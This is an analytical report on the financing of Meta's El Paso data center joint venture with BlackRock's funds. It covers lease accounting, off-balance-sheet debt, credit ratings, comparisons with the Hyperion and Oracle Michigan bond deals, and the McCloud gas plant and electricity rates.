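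The fourth test is the closest call at El Paso, because it includes the value the tenant guarantees even when a payment under the guarantee is not probable. A guarantee can therefore change the type of lease even if it adds nothing to the liability.

This is a rough calculation if the threshold has fallen to $11.7 billion when the first term ends, as on the repayment schedule used earlier. At a 6% discount rate, four years of rent is worth $5.5 billion when the lease begins and the guaranteed value is worth $9.3 billion, for a total of $14.8 billion, or 106% of the construction cost. The total stays above 90% of that cost until the discount rate reaches about 11%, which is much higher than Meta's borrowing costs.

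On those numbers, El Paso would be a finance lease. However, the test uses the fair value of the finished campus, which could be well above $14 billion. If the campus were worth $16.9 billion, which would include the roughly $2.9 billion of financing costs, the same rent and guarantee would equal 88% of its value and the lease would qualify as an operating lease. The guarantee's undisclosed conditions could also reduce the amount Meta has to count.

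When Meta announced the Hyperion venture, it called the leases there "operating lease agreements". The same rough calculation for Hyperion also comes to more than 100% of the construction cost, so Meta presumably expects a higher fair value or counts less of the guarantee. The label is a good sign of Meta's intentions, but it is provisional because companies settle the classification when a lease begins, which at Hyperion will be in 2029.

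The lease classification could also affect how Meta accounts for the transfer of the property. In a sale and leaseback, the seller cannot treat the transfer as a sale if it rents the property back under a finance lease. It has to keep the property on its books and record the money it received as a loan. This gives Meta a much stronger reason to want operating leases than the difference in yearly expenses does.

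### The dispute over hidden debt

Critics argue that these deals let technology companies borrow without showing the debt, and Moody's warning about short leases with guarantees reflects the same concern. The earlier example of a weak market in 2036 supports the critics, because Meta loses as much as it would if it were the sole owner and borrower. If Meta had borrowed the full $14 billion, it would have recorded all of it as debt. Under the venture, it would record a lease liability starting at about $5.5 billion, no earlier than 2028.

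The treatment depends on three judgments that can all be true, though they seem to conflict. Meta is not reasonably certain to stay, its departure is likely enough to make remarketing the most important activity, and a payment under the guarantee is not probable. Suppose, for example, that Meta has a 70% chance of renewing at each of the four exit dates. It then has a 24% chance of staying all 20 years and a 76% chance of leaving at some point. If the campus is worth less than the threshold in half of the cases where Meta leaves, the chance of a payment is 38%.

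Meta could therefore make all three judgments in good faith. In this example, a 38% chance of paying several billion dollars would appear on the balance sheet as zero, which is what critics object to.

Estimates of the hidden total depend on which obligations are included. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) puts the leases that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle have signed but not yet started at about $1.3 trillion. Meta's September figure would be more than a quarter of that. Nikkei, the Japanese business newspaper, has reportedly estimated $1.65 trillion for five technology firms. If they are the same five, its figure probably includes other obligations too.

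InternetUA reported that Bloomberg's September total for Meta alone was about $825 billion. This includes the $355.7 billion of unstarted leases, the $454.5 billion of other firm commitments and up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity that Meta may have to buy. Much of this is more like orders for future purchases than debt. A company that orders servers for next year owes the money only when the supplier delivers, and it gets the servers in return.

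Such totals also add up future payments without discounting them, so they look larger than a loan of equal value. Twenty years of rent at El Paso would total almost $32 billion but would be worth $18 billion when the lease began.

In another respect, the $825 billion is too low. Its three parts make up the whole total, so it excludes the guarantees, which have thresholds of about $28 billion at Hyperion and $13 billion at El Paso. It also probably includes only four years of El Paso's rent. If Meta stays for 20, it will pay about $25 billion more in rent than the total includes.

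Defenders of the accounting can reply that Meta discloses the obligations. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, led to rules requiring companies to disclose important off-balance-sheet arrangements. Meta's note on Hyperion gives the rent, the threshold and the maximum exposure, and explains why Meta does not consolidate the venture. That is enough for a careful reader to make a rough estimate of the risk.

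Investors do react to the disclosures. On October 22, the day after the date of Meta's September report, 界面新闻's *AI支出计划引发担忧，Meta信用风险指标升至新高* (2026) reported that an indicator of Meta's credit risk had reached a new high amid concern over its AI spending plans. The commitments may not have been the only cause, since Meta had just raised its spending forecast and, as Rijo notes, disclosed in the same filing that it had set aside money for the New Mexico penalty.

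As btw.media points out, Meta reports its unstarted leases as one large total, without showing which sites they cover, how much capacity they provide or why the total changed from one quarter to the next. Meta explains Hyperion separately, but outsiders cannot analyze most of the other leases the same way. As Meta signs more ventures, it may combine them in a single note, which would make El Paso's terms harder to follow.

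Defenders can also argue that outside investors share the risks and gains. BlackRock's funds could lose their $1.3 billion of equity, and noteholders could lose money if an appraisal is too high or Meta defaults. In a strong market, the funds would take 80% of any gain on the campus. These are good reasons not to treat the venture as wholly Meta's, but weaker reasons for recording so little of the guarantee, because the funds' equity is less than a tenth of what the campus will cost and Meta covers most losses beyond it.

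Meta's quarterly accounts are unaudited, so its auditor will first give an opinion on accounts that include the El Paso venture in the 2026 annual report, due in early 2027. US auditors must describe any "critical audit matters", meaning important items that required especially difficult judgment. The decision not to consolidate El Paso could qualify because it depends on forecasts of property values and Meta's needs many years ahead.

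### How rating agencies adjust Meta's debt

Rating agencies start with a company's reported debt and add obligations they consider similar. S&P normally adds lease liabilities, including those for operating leases, so it would count the El Paso rent as debt once the leases begin, even if Meta does not.

The guarantee is more contentious because S&P counted the Hyperion guarantee as zero in Meta's debt, yet relied on Meta's support when it rated the El Paso notes. The two positions are compatible, since the rating depends on whether Meta would pay what it owed, while the debt calculation depends on how likely Meta is to owe anything.

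A middle course would be to add the expected cost. For El Paso, a 38% chance of a payment averaging $4 billion gives about $1.5 billion before discounting. This is far below the threshold, but adding it would avoid treating a substantial risk as zero.

The choice makes little difference to Meta's rating while there are only a few such deals. In the first half of 2026, Meta earned $54 billion before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, or about $108 billion at a yearly rate. Adding El Paso's entire $13 billion threshold to Meta's debt would raise the ratio of debt to earnings by 0.12. Ten ventures of the same size would raise it by 1.2, nearly as much as the total ratio of 1.3 that S&P forecasts for 2028.

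## Two comparable deals: Meta in Louisiana and Oracle in Michigan

Two earlier bond sales are the closest comparisons for the El Paso deal. In October 2025, Meta and Blue Owl Capital financed Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana. In April 2026, the developer Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone financed a campus in Michigan for Oracle. Hyperion has the same tenant as El Paso and very similar contracts. The Michigan campus is about the same size as the El Paso campus, but Oracle has weaker credit than Meta and signed a much longer lease.

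### Hyperion and the Beignet notes

Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the Hyperion venture and Meta owns 20%. They agreed to share about $27 billion of development costs, a term Meta later defined the same way at El Paso. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* gives the capacity as 2.064 GW.

Beignet Investor, the holding company for Blue Owl's stake, borrowed $27.3 billion. Its notes mature in May 2049 and pay 6.581%, 2.25 percentage points above Treasury yields at the time of the sale. S&P rated them A+, one notch below Meta. Fortune (2025) called the sale the largest private debt offering ever and noted that only one agency had rated it. The bond manager Pimco bought about $18 billion of the notes and BlackRock funds bought more than $3 billion, together more than three-quarters of the issue.

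Pimco's chief investment officer, Dan Ivascyn, said in 2026 that the firm did not want to be overweight in AI infrastructure (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Andrew Keches of Barclays suggested that large anchor investors will accept some concentration if it helps them establish a market. Anchor investors can also negotiate the price, and Pimco got a very good deal. Private Equity Insights reported in *Pimco books $2bn gain on $27bn Meta data centre debt* that within about a week, Pimco had made a paper profit of about $2 billion and sold more than $1 billion of the notes.

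The gain did not last. The yields below are estimates that assume Beignet Investor repays the notes in 20 equal yearly payments once Meta starts paying rent.

| Date | Price, cents on the dollar | Approximate yield |
|---|---|---|
| Sale, October 2025 | 100 | 6.6% |
| Late October 2025 | 110 | 5.6% |
| Late July 2026 | 96 | 7.0% |
| September 22, 2026 | 94.4 | 7.2% |

At the September price, Pimco's original $18 billion holding would show a loss of roughly $1 billion, Wise calculated.

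Meta's rent at Hyperion starts on June 1, 2029, and the lease allows five consecutive four-year terms, according to highyieldharry in *Credit's role in the AI Buildout*. Meta can therefore first leave in mid-2033, and the notes mature when the fifth term ends. If construction runs late, Meta must still pay full rent and gets the money back gradually as credits, according to findvalue23 in *Study*, an investor's newsletter.

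Accounts of Hyperion's guarantee differ on whom it protects. According to a Wall Street Journal article attached to Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (2026), Meta would make up the difference if it left and the campus sold for less than what the bondholders were owed plus Blue Owl's investment and a modest profit. A Blue Owl managing director told the newspaper the firm was aiming for "fixed-income risk with an equity-like return". S&P, quoted in testimony attached to the same motion, wrote only that the guarantee would cover the remaining debt "in most plausible cases".

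The guarantee's initial threshold of $28 billion is too low to cover both the notes and Blue Owl's equity of about $3 billion. The newspaper's account could still be right if the threshold falls more slowly than the debt. On the assumed repayment schedule, Beignet Investor would owe about $24 billion by 2033, so a threshold still close to $28 billion would cover the debt, Blue Owl's equity, and some profit.

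In January 2026, Earthjustice filed a motion for two groups asking Louisiana's utility regulator to investigate the venture. Meta owned Laidley, the company that signed a 15-year electricity contract for Hyperion, when the regulator approved three new gas plants to serve the campus. The venture now owns Laidley. The groups argued that Meta's guarantee of Laidley's payments might no longer be enforceable, and that Meta could leave long before the electricity contract ended.

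The enforceability argument is uncertain, because selling a subsidiary does not by itself cancel a guarantee, and the motion cites no clause that would end this one. The mismatch in dates is a more serious problem. If Meta left in 2033, Laidley would still owe the utility for years of service to an empty campus. Meta's guarantee of those payments has a cap, so other electricity customers could have to pay anything above it.

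### How closely El Paso copies Hyperion

赵 reported Viviane Gosselin's view that El Paso is almost a copy of Hyperion. The table compares the two deals to check that view. Dollar amounts are in billions.

| Term | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Blue Owl's funds 80%, Meta 20% | BlackRock's funds 80%, Meta 20% |
| Capacity | 2.064 GW | 0.96 to 1 GW |
| Development cost | 27 | 14 |
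| Partner's cash at closing | 7 | 4.9 |
| Payment to Meta at closing | 3 | 1 |
| Notes | 27.3 | 12.55 |
| Partner's equity | About 3 | About 1.3 |
| Equity as a share of the partner's debt and equity | 10% | 9% |
| Lease | 4 years, extendable to 20 | 4 years, extendable to 20 |
| Start of rent | June 2029 | 2028 |
| Length of guarantee | 16 years | 16 years |
| Initial threshold divided by notes | 1.03 | 1.04 |
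| Overruns Meta pays alone | Above 105% of budget | Above 105% of budget |
| Maturity of notes | May 2049 | November 2048 |
| S&P rating | A+ | A+ |
| Other ratings | None | AA- from Fitch and KBRA |
| Yield at sale | 6.581% | 7.534% |
| Spread at sale | 2.25 points | 2.875 points |

Gosselin's description is largely accurate. The lease, the guarantee period and the overrun limit are the same in both deals, and the equity and the threshold are almost the same relative to the debt. Meta also brought in its partner at a similar stage. Its land and unfinished buildings at Hyperion must have been worth about $4.8 billion, or 18% of the development cost, for the payments at closing to produce an 80/20 split. At El Paso, they were worth 16% of the development cost.

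Hyperion had only one rating, whereas BlackRock added ratings from Fitch and KBRA, but not Moody's, at El Paso. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) connected Hyperion's single rating with the doubts Moody's later expressed about how such deals appear in Meta's accounts. Extra ratings can bring in buyers whose rules require more than one, which would have been useful in a week when investors were reluctant.

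Meta can reportedly leave El Paso if an accident causes a delay of more than 18 months. It could owe rent during ordinary delays and still be allowed to leave after a disaster, so Hyperion's contracts may include the same right.

The known terms of the two deals match closely, so Hyperion is the best guide to El Paso's unpublished terms. Hyperion's notes mature 20 years after rent begins. If El Paso follows the same pattern, Meta's rent there starts around November 2028, possibly on a fixed date for the whole campus. El Paso's guarantee might cover BlackRock's equity as well as the notes. In that case, if Meta left in a weak market, BlackRock's funds would lose less and Meta would pay more than in the earlier 2036 example.

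### Oracle's campus in Michigan

Related Digital, the data center business of the property developer Related Companies, is building the Michigan campus in Saline Township, Washtenaw County. Oracle will rent all of it to run computing for OpenAI. KBRA (2026) gives the capacity as 974 MW in four buildings, a "core" building and the three computing halls it serves.

The project took months to finance. Local officials at first rejected the land use changes it needed, and Blackstone paused its talks until the developer reached an agreement with the township. Blue Owl considered investing but withdrew. Blackstone eventually put in about $2 billion, half of what it had first considered, and a planned construction loan became a bond sale. Lenders also demanded lease changes requiring Oracle to pay even if it did not use all the capacity. This history comes from Bisnow's *Related, Oracle Finalizing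 $16B Data Center Financing Deal*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting.

Bank of America sold $14 billion of notes on April 24, 2026, and Pimco bought about $10 billion of them. The notes mature in 2045, carry a 7.5% coupon and sold at 98.75 cents on the dollar, according to Barbuscia, Mutua and Wong's *Oracle data centre US$16 bil financing gets over the line*. The small discount raises the yield to about 7.65%. *Kirkland Advises Related Digital on Lease and Financing* (2026), by the developer's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, announced that the financing had closed.

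KBRA describes the four leases as long-term but does not give their length. Repayment of the notes does not rely on Oracle renewing the leases, and the builders expect to finish between December 2026 and January 2028. Leases that start around then would have to run for about 17 or 18 years to support the notes until 2045. That is consistent with Oracle's electricity agreement for the campus, which runs for more than 17 years (Oracle, 2025).

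Oracle's guarantee works differently from Meta's. An Oracle subsidiary signed the leases, and Oracle Corporation guarantees what the subsidiary owes. If the Michigan campus lost half its value in 2036, Oracle would pay nothing extra but would have to keep paying rent. In the same situation, Meta could leave El Paso but would owe a payment based on the fall in value.

By a rough calculation, Oracle's commitment totals about $29 billion. Repaying $14 billion at 7.5% in seventeen equal yearly payments takes about $1.5 billion a year. KBRA expects the project's income to average 1.14 times its debt payments, which implies rent of about $1.7 billion a year for seventeen years. Meta's firm commitment at El Paso, before any guarantee payment, is about $6.4 billion.

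The same ratio leaves about $200 million a year for the owners, or roughly 10% of their $2 billion in equity. It also leaves little room for a shortfall in rent, so the leases put most of the operating risk on Oracle. Oracle pays all the running costs and maintains the buildings. Its rent starts on a fixed date, and late delivery does not entitle it to end the leases. Related Companies provides a limited guarantee during construction, and the budget includes a contingency of about 12%.

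The Michigan lenders also have a more direct claim on the property. Their borrower will own the campus, according to Paul Hastings (2026), the law firm that advised the banks. The El Paso borrower owns only a stake in the company that owns the campus. KBRA warns that a fire, a government seizure or the release of a building could reduce the Michigan collateral, which therefore almost certainly includes the buildings.

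The property matters more with a tenant like Oracle, which is more likely than Meta to default. US bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt tenant abandon a lease and generally limits the landlord's claim for future rent to between one and three years' worth. If Oracle went bankrupt, the Michigan lenders might therefore have to recover most of their money by selling the campus or finding another tenant.

### Cost per gigawatt

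Although the headline figures for the three campuses cover different things, Michigan has the highest cost per gigawatt, at about $16.4 billion, compared with $14.6 billion at El Paso (using 960 MW) and $13.1 billion at Hyperion.

Meta's figures cover construction but not interest or other financing costs. Blackstone's *Related Digital Announces Financing for $16 Billion Oracle Data Center Project* (2026) gives $16 billion for Michigan, which equals the notes and equity combined, so it almost certainly includes interest during construction. It is fairer to compare all the money raised for each project, including Meta's 20% share of construction. The table is in billions of dollars.

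| | Hyperion | El Paso | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 27.3 | 12.55 | 14.0 |
| Partner's or developers' equity | 3.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Meta's share of construction | 5.4 | 2.8 | – |
| Total | 35.7 | 16.7 | 16.0 |
| Total per gigawatt | 17.3 | 17.3 | 16.4 |

Most of the apparent difference disappears, and Michigan becomes slightly cheaper. The Michigan project is closer to completion, so its notes cover less interest before rent begins. Oracle is also paying separately for new transmission lines, a substation and batteries. Meta's budgets include some power equipment but probably leave out the gas plants that serve its campuses.

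The remaining 5% gap is too small to tell which campus is cheaper to build. Related Digital puts the Michigan campus's capacity at more than a gigawatt, rather than 974 MW, and El Paso's capacity is uncertain by 4%. Hyperion may also cost more than $27 billion. Global Finance's *The New Power Of Private Credit* puts Meta's 20% of the construction funding at $5.76 billion, which implies a total of $28.8 billion. The higher total may include the first 5% of overruns, which the owners would share. None of the totals appears to include servers.

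Meta's plan to expand Hyperion to 5 GW for more than $50 billion looks much cheaper, at about $10 billion per gigawatt. Quartz (2026) reports that Meta alone owns the expansion, so that figure may exclude the cost of financing a separate company. Subtracting the first phase would leave only about $8 billion for each additional gigawatt. Reusing the land, roads and power connections might save some money but is unlikely to save 40%, so the $50 billion is better read as a minimum.

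### What the tenant and the contracts each explain

Tenant credit explains the difference in ratings. KBRA rated the El Paso notes AA- and the Michigan notes BBB, five notches lower, and each rating matches that of the tenant. Oracle's rating was two notches above junk, equivalent to BBB, in early 2026, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). KBRA said it could raise the Michigan rating after construction if Oracle's credit improved.

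The yields are much closer together than the ratings. El Paso's notes paid 7.53% in July, and Michigan's paid about 7.65% in April. The long lease, the direct collateral and Pimco's willingness to buy most of the issue probably lowered Michigan's yield. Michigan's notes also mature three years sooner. El Paso's notes were sold after several more months of heavy AI borrowing, which may have raised their yield. Two yields are not enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

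Comparing each project's debt with its tenant's own bonds removes much of the effect of tenant credit. When Beignet Investor sold the Hyperion notes at 6.58%, a comparable Meta bond yielded about 5.5%, The Wall Street Journal reported. The 1.1-point gap seems to compensate investors for a separate borrower, an unfinished campus and a lease Meta can leave. findvalue23 estimated that such a premium would cost $6.5 billion over 24 years, assuming the debt never falls. On the repayment schedule used here, a one-point premium would cost about $4.4 billion.

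But most of that gap closed within days. The Hyperion notes traded at 110 cents on the dollar, which put their yield at about 5.6%, almost the same as Meta's own bonds, though none of the contracts had changed. Much of the original premium must therefore have been the price of selling a very large issue of a new kind of bond to a few buyers.

The premium was larger for Oracle. In late 2025, banks were arranging a $38 billion loan for two other Oracle campuses, in Texas and Wisconsin, at about 6.4%. That was almost two percentage points above the yield on Oracle's comparable bonds, even though Oracle had signed 15-year leases. Lenders who worry about the tenant's credit must also consider what the buildings would be worth without it as a tenant, so weaker credit can increase the premium itself. The size of the loan may also have contributed, since the banks needed more than 30 lenders.

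A strong tenant does not guarantee cheap debt either, as CleanSpark found with its data center for Meta. Clifford Chance offers a more controlled comparison of two projects, River Bend and Beacon Point, which one sponsor financed about six weeks apart with the same repayment structure. At River Bend, a large cloud company guaranteed the lease of an unrated tenant. At Beacon Point, a highly rated company leased the space directly, and the notes paid about 0.2 percentage points less interest. The law firm cautions that the timing and construction protections also differed.

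Hyperion and El Paso are the best pair for studying changes in the market because they share a tenant and nearly all their terms. El Paso's yield at sale was 0.95 percentage points higher. The table uses the rise in the average spread on Meta's ordinary bonds over the year to July 2026 to split that increase.

| Part of the increase | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Higher Treasury yields | 0.33 |
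| Wider spreads on Meta's own bonds | 0.45 |
| Everything else | 0.18 |
| Total, after rounding | 0.95 |

On this estimate, over 80% of the increase had nothing to do with El Paso. The 0.45 is approximate because it averages bonds of different lengths and covers slightly more than the nine months between the two sales. Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026) supports the same conclusion, reporting that nearly every part of Meta's $25 billion sale of ordinary bonds in April carried a higher spread than in October.

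No similar calculation can isolate the effect of the lease, because Meta signed both of the short leases with value guarantees and Oracle signed the long one. Separating the effect of the lease from that of the tenant would require a long-lease bond with Meta as tenant, sold at about the same time as El Paso's notes, or at least a July market price for the Michigan notes. The prices also reflect only what investors expected. All three campuses are still under construction, and neither of Meta's guarantees can be tested at a lease expiry until the early 2030s.

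## Electricity for the campus: supply, cost and emissions

The El Paso campus will need more electricity than El Paso Electric, the local utility, can currently deliver. The utility plans to supply the campus partly from its existing system and partly from McCloud, a new gas plant next to the site. On December 3, 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved McCloud and required Meta to pay all of the plant's costs (Walton, 2026, *Texas PUC approves El Paso Electric's $500M gas plant*).

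El Paso lies outside ERCOT, the grid and power market that serve most of Texas. Inside ERCOT, private companies build power plants and lose money if they can't sell the power. El Paso Electric, a regulated monopoly, builds its own plants with the commission's permission and recovers the cost, plus a return, from its customers. If it builds a plant for one customer, all the others can end up helping to pay for it.

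### From 220 megawatts to a gigawatt

The electricity customer is Wurldwide LLC, a Meta subsidiary. In August 2024, El Paso Electric applied for a special rate to serve it. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Proposed Order* (2025) describes a data center with a peak demand of "over 100 megawatts" and a load factor above 90%, meaning its average demand would be more than 90% of its peak. Argus Media reports that the original request was for 220 MW, which is consistent with the order's "over 100 megawatts."

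The forecast then grew to more than 440 MW by 2027 and potentially 1 GW by 2029. The table compares this demand with the supply that Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counts for the campus.

| Stage | Demand, MW | Identified supply, MW |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 220 | 220 from the existing system |
| 2027 | More than 440 | 586, including 366 from McCloud |
| 2029 | Up to 1,000 | 586, plus whatever the utility adds |

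About 414 MW, or two-fifths of the full campus, depends on power plants and lines that El Paso Electric has not yet added. The utility's record peak demand is roughly 2,400 MW, so a one-gigawatt campus would raise it by around 40%.

El Paso Electric expects more than 440 MW of demand in 2027, although Meta does not expect the first computing capacity until 2028. Testing could explain part of the difference, because a data center draws power for months before it does useful work, but it would not normally need 440 MW. The utility may have planned for the earliest possible date, or Meta's schedule may have slipped since the filing.

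If the McCloud plant is ready in 2027 but the buildings are not, Meta will have to pay for a plant it cannot fully use. It would be more expensive if the buildings were ready before the plant, because the venture would own finished buildings without enough electricity, and Meta might still owe rent on them, as it would at Hyperion.

### How the McCloud plant works

The McCloud gas plant will have 813 generators of 450 kilowatts each, for a total of 366 megawatts, on 31 acres beside the campus. Enchanted Rock, a Houston company now called ERock, will build and operate the plant, according to *El Paso Electric proposes $473 million gas plant* (Perez, 2026).

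The McCloud plant will at first be "islanded", serving the data center without a connection to El Paso Electric's transmission system. The utility expects this "bridge period" to last up to five years, during which it plans to expand its own generation and transmission. It will then ask the commission for approval to connect McCloud to the grid. After that, the campus would draw on the whole system, and McCloud's output could go to any customer.

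El Paso Electric chose this arrangement because Meta wanted power sooner than the ordinary system could provide it. The existing system can supply the 220 MW for the first part of the campus, which the utility calls Region 1. The rest of the demand comes from the expansion, Region 2. Large gas turbines could have served Region 2, but the utility estimated that they would take up to three years to obtain. Manufacturers can deliver small generators faster, and a plant that serves a single site doesn't have to wait for new long-distance lines.

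An islanded plant needs its own reserves because it cannot import power when something breaks. Region 2 needs a little over 220 MW in 2027, which about 490 of the 813 generators could produce. The other 320 or so would cover breakdowns, maintenance and further growth. Using many small generators also limits the effect of a failure, since losing one removes less than half a megawatt, whereas losing one large turbine could shut down the whole expansion.

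The design costs more. The utility estimated $473 million in January 2026, and the City of El Paso's *City Opposes Proposed McCloud Generation CCN* (2026) gave a figure of $551.8 million in June. The table compares both estimates with Newman 6, a 228 MW gas plant that El Paso Electric opened in 2023.

| | Cost, $ million | Capacity, MW | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newman 6 | 217 | 228 | $950 |
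| McCloud, January estimate | 473 | 366 | $1,290 |
| McCloud, June estimate | 551.8 | 366 | $1,510 |

McCloud costs nearly 60% more per kilowatt than Newman 6 did. Some of the difference may reflect inflation, because turbine prices have risen sharply since 2023. The city argues that turbines in the utility's long-term plan would still be cheaper, burn less fuel and last longer.

The higher price can make sense for Meta. At Newman 6's cost per kilowatt, a 366 MW plant would cost about $350 million, $200 million less than McCloud. Meta's estimated rent on 220 MW of the campus is around $350 million a year, excluding servers, so paying $200 million extra to open that capacity even one year earlier is reasonable. Other customers gain nothing from the earlier opening, which is a strong argument for charging the extra cost to Meta.

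### The case for and against the plant

A Texas utility needs a certificate of convenience and necessity before it builds a power plant, and must show that the public needs the plant and that the plant is a sound choice. El Paso Electric applied for the certificate for the McCloud plant in December 2025, according to Cleanview, and later amended the application when Meta enlarged the campus to one gigawatt.

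When the city joined the case in January 2026, Mayor Renard Johnson said this did not mean the city was opposed and that it routinely took part in the utility's cases. By June, settlement talks had failed to produce the protections the city wanted, and the city asked the commission to reject the plant.

Much of the city's testimony concerned how El Paso Electric chose the project. The utility had sought no competitive bids and had adopted the project at Wurldwide's direction, without studying the long-term costs and benefits or the effect on customers' rates. The city's expert also questioned whether small modular plants had a long enough record to show they were reliable, and whether anyone would need McCloud after 2029 if the campus stopped growing.

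El Paso Electric replied that Meta had asked for the plant and would pay for it. That partly answers the complaint about bids, because customers who pay nothing have little reason to care whether the plant could have been cheaper. The answer is weak if those customers later take over the plant, because they would get equipment that somebody else had chosen mainly for speed.

El Paso Electric also explained in its filing why it had ruled out solar power. The utility accepted that solar panels and batteries could "theoretically" supply the campus, The Texas Tribune reported, but wrote that they would need thousands of acres next to the site, which were not available. That estimate is plausible, because producing as much electricity in a year as Region 2 is likely to use would take roughly 660 MW of solar panels, which typically cover 4,000 acres or more. Meta's site covers just over 1,000 acres.

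A solar farm has to be next to the campus only if the campus stays off the grid. Otherwise, it could send its power through the utility's lines, although it might have to wait for those lines to expand. A mixed design could also have used gas at night and solar during the day. Pskowski (2026), in *Texas Electric Utility Only Considered Gas*, reports that El Paso Electric considered only gas. The filing gives good reasons for rejecting an all-solar plant but weaker ones for not studying a combination.

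Administrative judges heard the case on July 8 and 9. City officials expected the judges' recommendation in October and a commission vote in December (City of El Paso, *City Continues Advocacy for Ratepayer Protections*, 2026). The judges issued their recommendation early, on September 24, and supported the plant, provided that El Paso Electric assured other customers they would not pay for it.

On September 28, the city council authorized a counteroffer asking for a "full hold harmless" from McCloud's costs (Ramirez, 2026, *City Council authorizes ongoing negotiations to protect ratepayers*). Under those terms, customers would never pay for the plant, even after it joins the grid.

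The city had asked the commission to reject the plant. The commission approved it in December but granted much of what the city wanted on payment. It also called on state lawmakers to address the cost issue, which suggests it did not see a condition on one plant as a lasting solution for large data centers.

### The special rate for the first 220 megawatts

Power for Region 1 falls under a different arrangement from McCloud. El Paso Electric's *Schedule No. 33A Large Economic Development Service Rate* (2025) took effect on August 1, 2025, and covers data centers with a peak demand above 50 MW. Its two main charges are a demand charge, based on the customer's highest half-hour of use in a month, and an energy charge, based on the number of kilowatt-hours used. The demand charge pays for the plants and lines needed to meet that peak.

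The table estimates Meta's yearly bill if Region 1 has a steady monthly peak of 220 MW and uses 90% of that on average.

| Charge | Rate | Yearly cost, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, June to September | $13.42 per kilowatt a month | 11.8 |
| Demand, October to May | $10.53 per kilowatt a month | 18.5 |
| Energy, summer weekday afternoons | 15.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | 15.6 |
| Energy, all other hours | 0.264 cents per kilowatt-hour | 4.3 |
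| Total | | 50.3 |

The total is about 2.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, before fuel and several smaller charges. Summer weekday afternoons make up 6% of Meta's use in this example but nearly a third of the bill, because air conditioning pushes the whole system toward its limit in those hours. Meta could save money by moving flexible computing work to the evening, though leaving costly AI chips idle would cancel out much of the saving.

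El Paso Electric agreed to the rate in a settlement with the city, the commission's staff, the steelmaker Vinton Steel and Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, a group of large industrial customers. Adrian Narvaez, a rate analyst on the commission's staff, testified in favor of it. No organization dedicated to household customers was a party, so households depended mainly on the city and the staff to represent them.

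The settlement requires El Paso Electric to show, in its first general rate case after service begins, that other customers are not subsidizing the data center. Each year, the utility must also review the extra cost of serving Wurldwide and give the results to the parties, though it may mark the report confidential. It cannot recover costs that arise solely from this customer through two special surcharges, which let a utility collect for new plants and lines between general rate cases.

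These rules work best for equipment that only Meta uses, such as its substation, and are harder to apply to shared costs. For example, Region 1 could use up the existing system's spare capacity, so that El Paso Electric then has to build another plant to keep up with ordinary growth. The new plant would serve everyone, so the utility could spread its cost across all customers even though Meta's arrival had made it necessary sooner.

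The rate also has a minimum bill. Each month Meta pays for the highest of three amounts: 50 MW, its actual peak, or 80% of its highest June-to-September peak in the past year. El Paso Electric had proposed 75%, but the parties raised it to 80%.

If Region 1 reached 220 MW in September and then closed, it would still owe demand charges on 176 MW through the following August, or about $22 million, as long as the account stayed open. After a year below 50 MW, the customer would move to a different rate for smaller data centers. The minimum therefore protects other customers fairly well against a temporary drop in demand, but for only about a year against a permanent closure. A separate service contract could add more protection.

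The rate lasts no more than five years from the start of service unless the regulator approves an extension. The electricity contracts for the Louisiana and Michigan campuses run at least three times as long. If service in El Paso starts in 2027, the special rate will end in 2032 without an extension. McCloud's bridge period will end the same year if it lasts the full five years. Based on the dates estimated earlier, Meta can first leave its lease at the end of 2032, so the utility may have to decide how to charge its largest customer before it knows whether that customer is staying.

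### Who pays if Meta's needs change

El Paso Electric will initially pay for McCloud with its own cash, borrowing and equity, then recover the money from Meta over time through a rate the commission has to approve. Headlines that describe Meta as funding the plant leave out the utility's upfront spending. The utility has half a billion dollars at stake until Meta has paid.

How well other customers are protected depends on how quickly the rate recovers that money. Utilities normally spread a plant's cost over its working life. Here, that would mean Meta paid for only the early years, and most of the cost would remain unrecovered when the bridge period ended. Transformers Magazine's *$500 M gas-powered plant for $10 B data centre* reports that the bridge period could last as little as one year. The table assumes a cost of $551.8 million, a 25-year life and an 8% return for the utility.

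| Length of bridge | Cost still unrecovered at normal pace, $ million | Yearly charge to recover everything, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 530 | 596 |
| 3 years | 486 | 214 |
| 5 years | 441 | 138 |

At the normal pace of cost recovery, Meta would pay an average of about $63 million a year over a five-year bridge, plus fuel and operating costs. Recovering everything in five years would raise that to $138 million. Full recovery would protect the public, and the extra $75 million a year is minor for a company that spent $34.9 billion on capital projects in one quarter.

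In its original application, El Paso Electric planned to "incorporate the cost of the plant into jurisdictional cost of service and retail rates" after the bridge period. Jacob Reyes, a spokesman for the utility, said existing customers would pay nothing unless the commission approved a request to do this. That was accurate, but it left open whether they would eventually pay. Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas, told Argus Media there was little precedent for a utility-owned plant that serves one customer temporarily.

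If Meta were using a gigawatt in 2032, it would account for about 30% of the system's peak demand. If the commission had allowed the utility to move $441 million into general rates that year, and all customers shared the cost in proportion to demand, Meta would pay about $130 million and other customers about $310 million, plus the utility's return.

Other customers would get the use of a 366 MW plant, so not all of the $310 million would be lost. Whether they got good value would depend on what else the utility could build. At Newman 6's cost per kilowatt, a new plant of the same size would cost about $350 million, which is less than the remaining cost of a five-year-old McCloud, and it would burn less fuel. However, a new plant would probably cost more than that in 2032. If the cost reached $1,500 per kilowatt, taking over McCloud would be cheaper.

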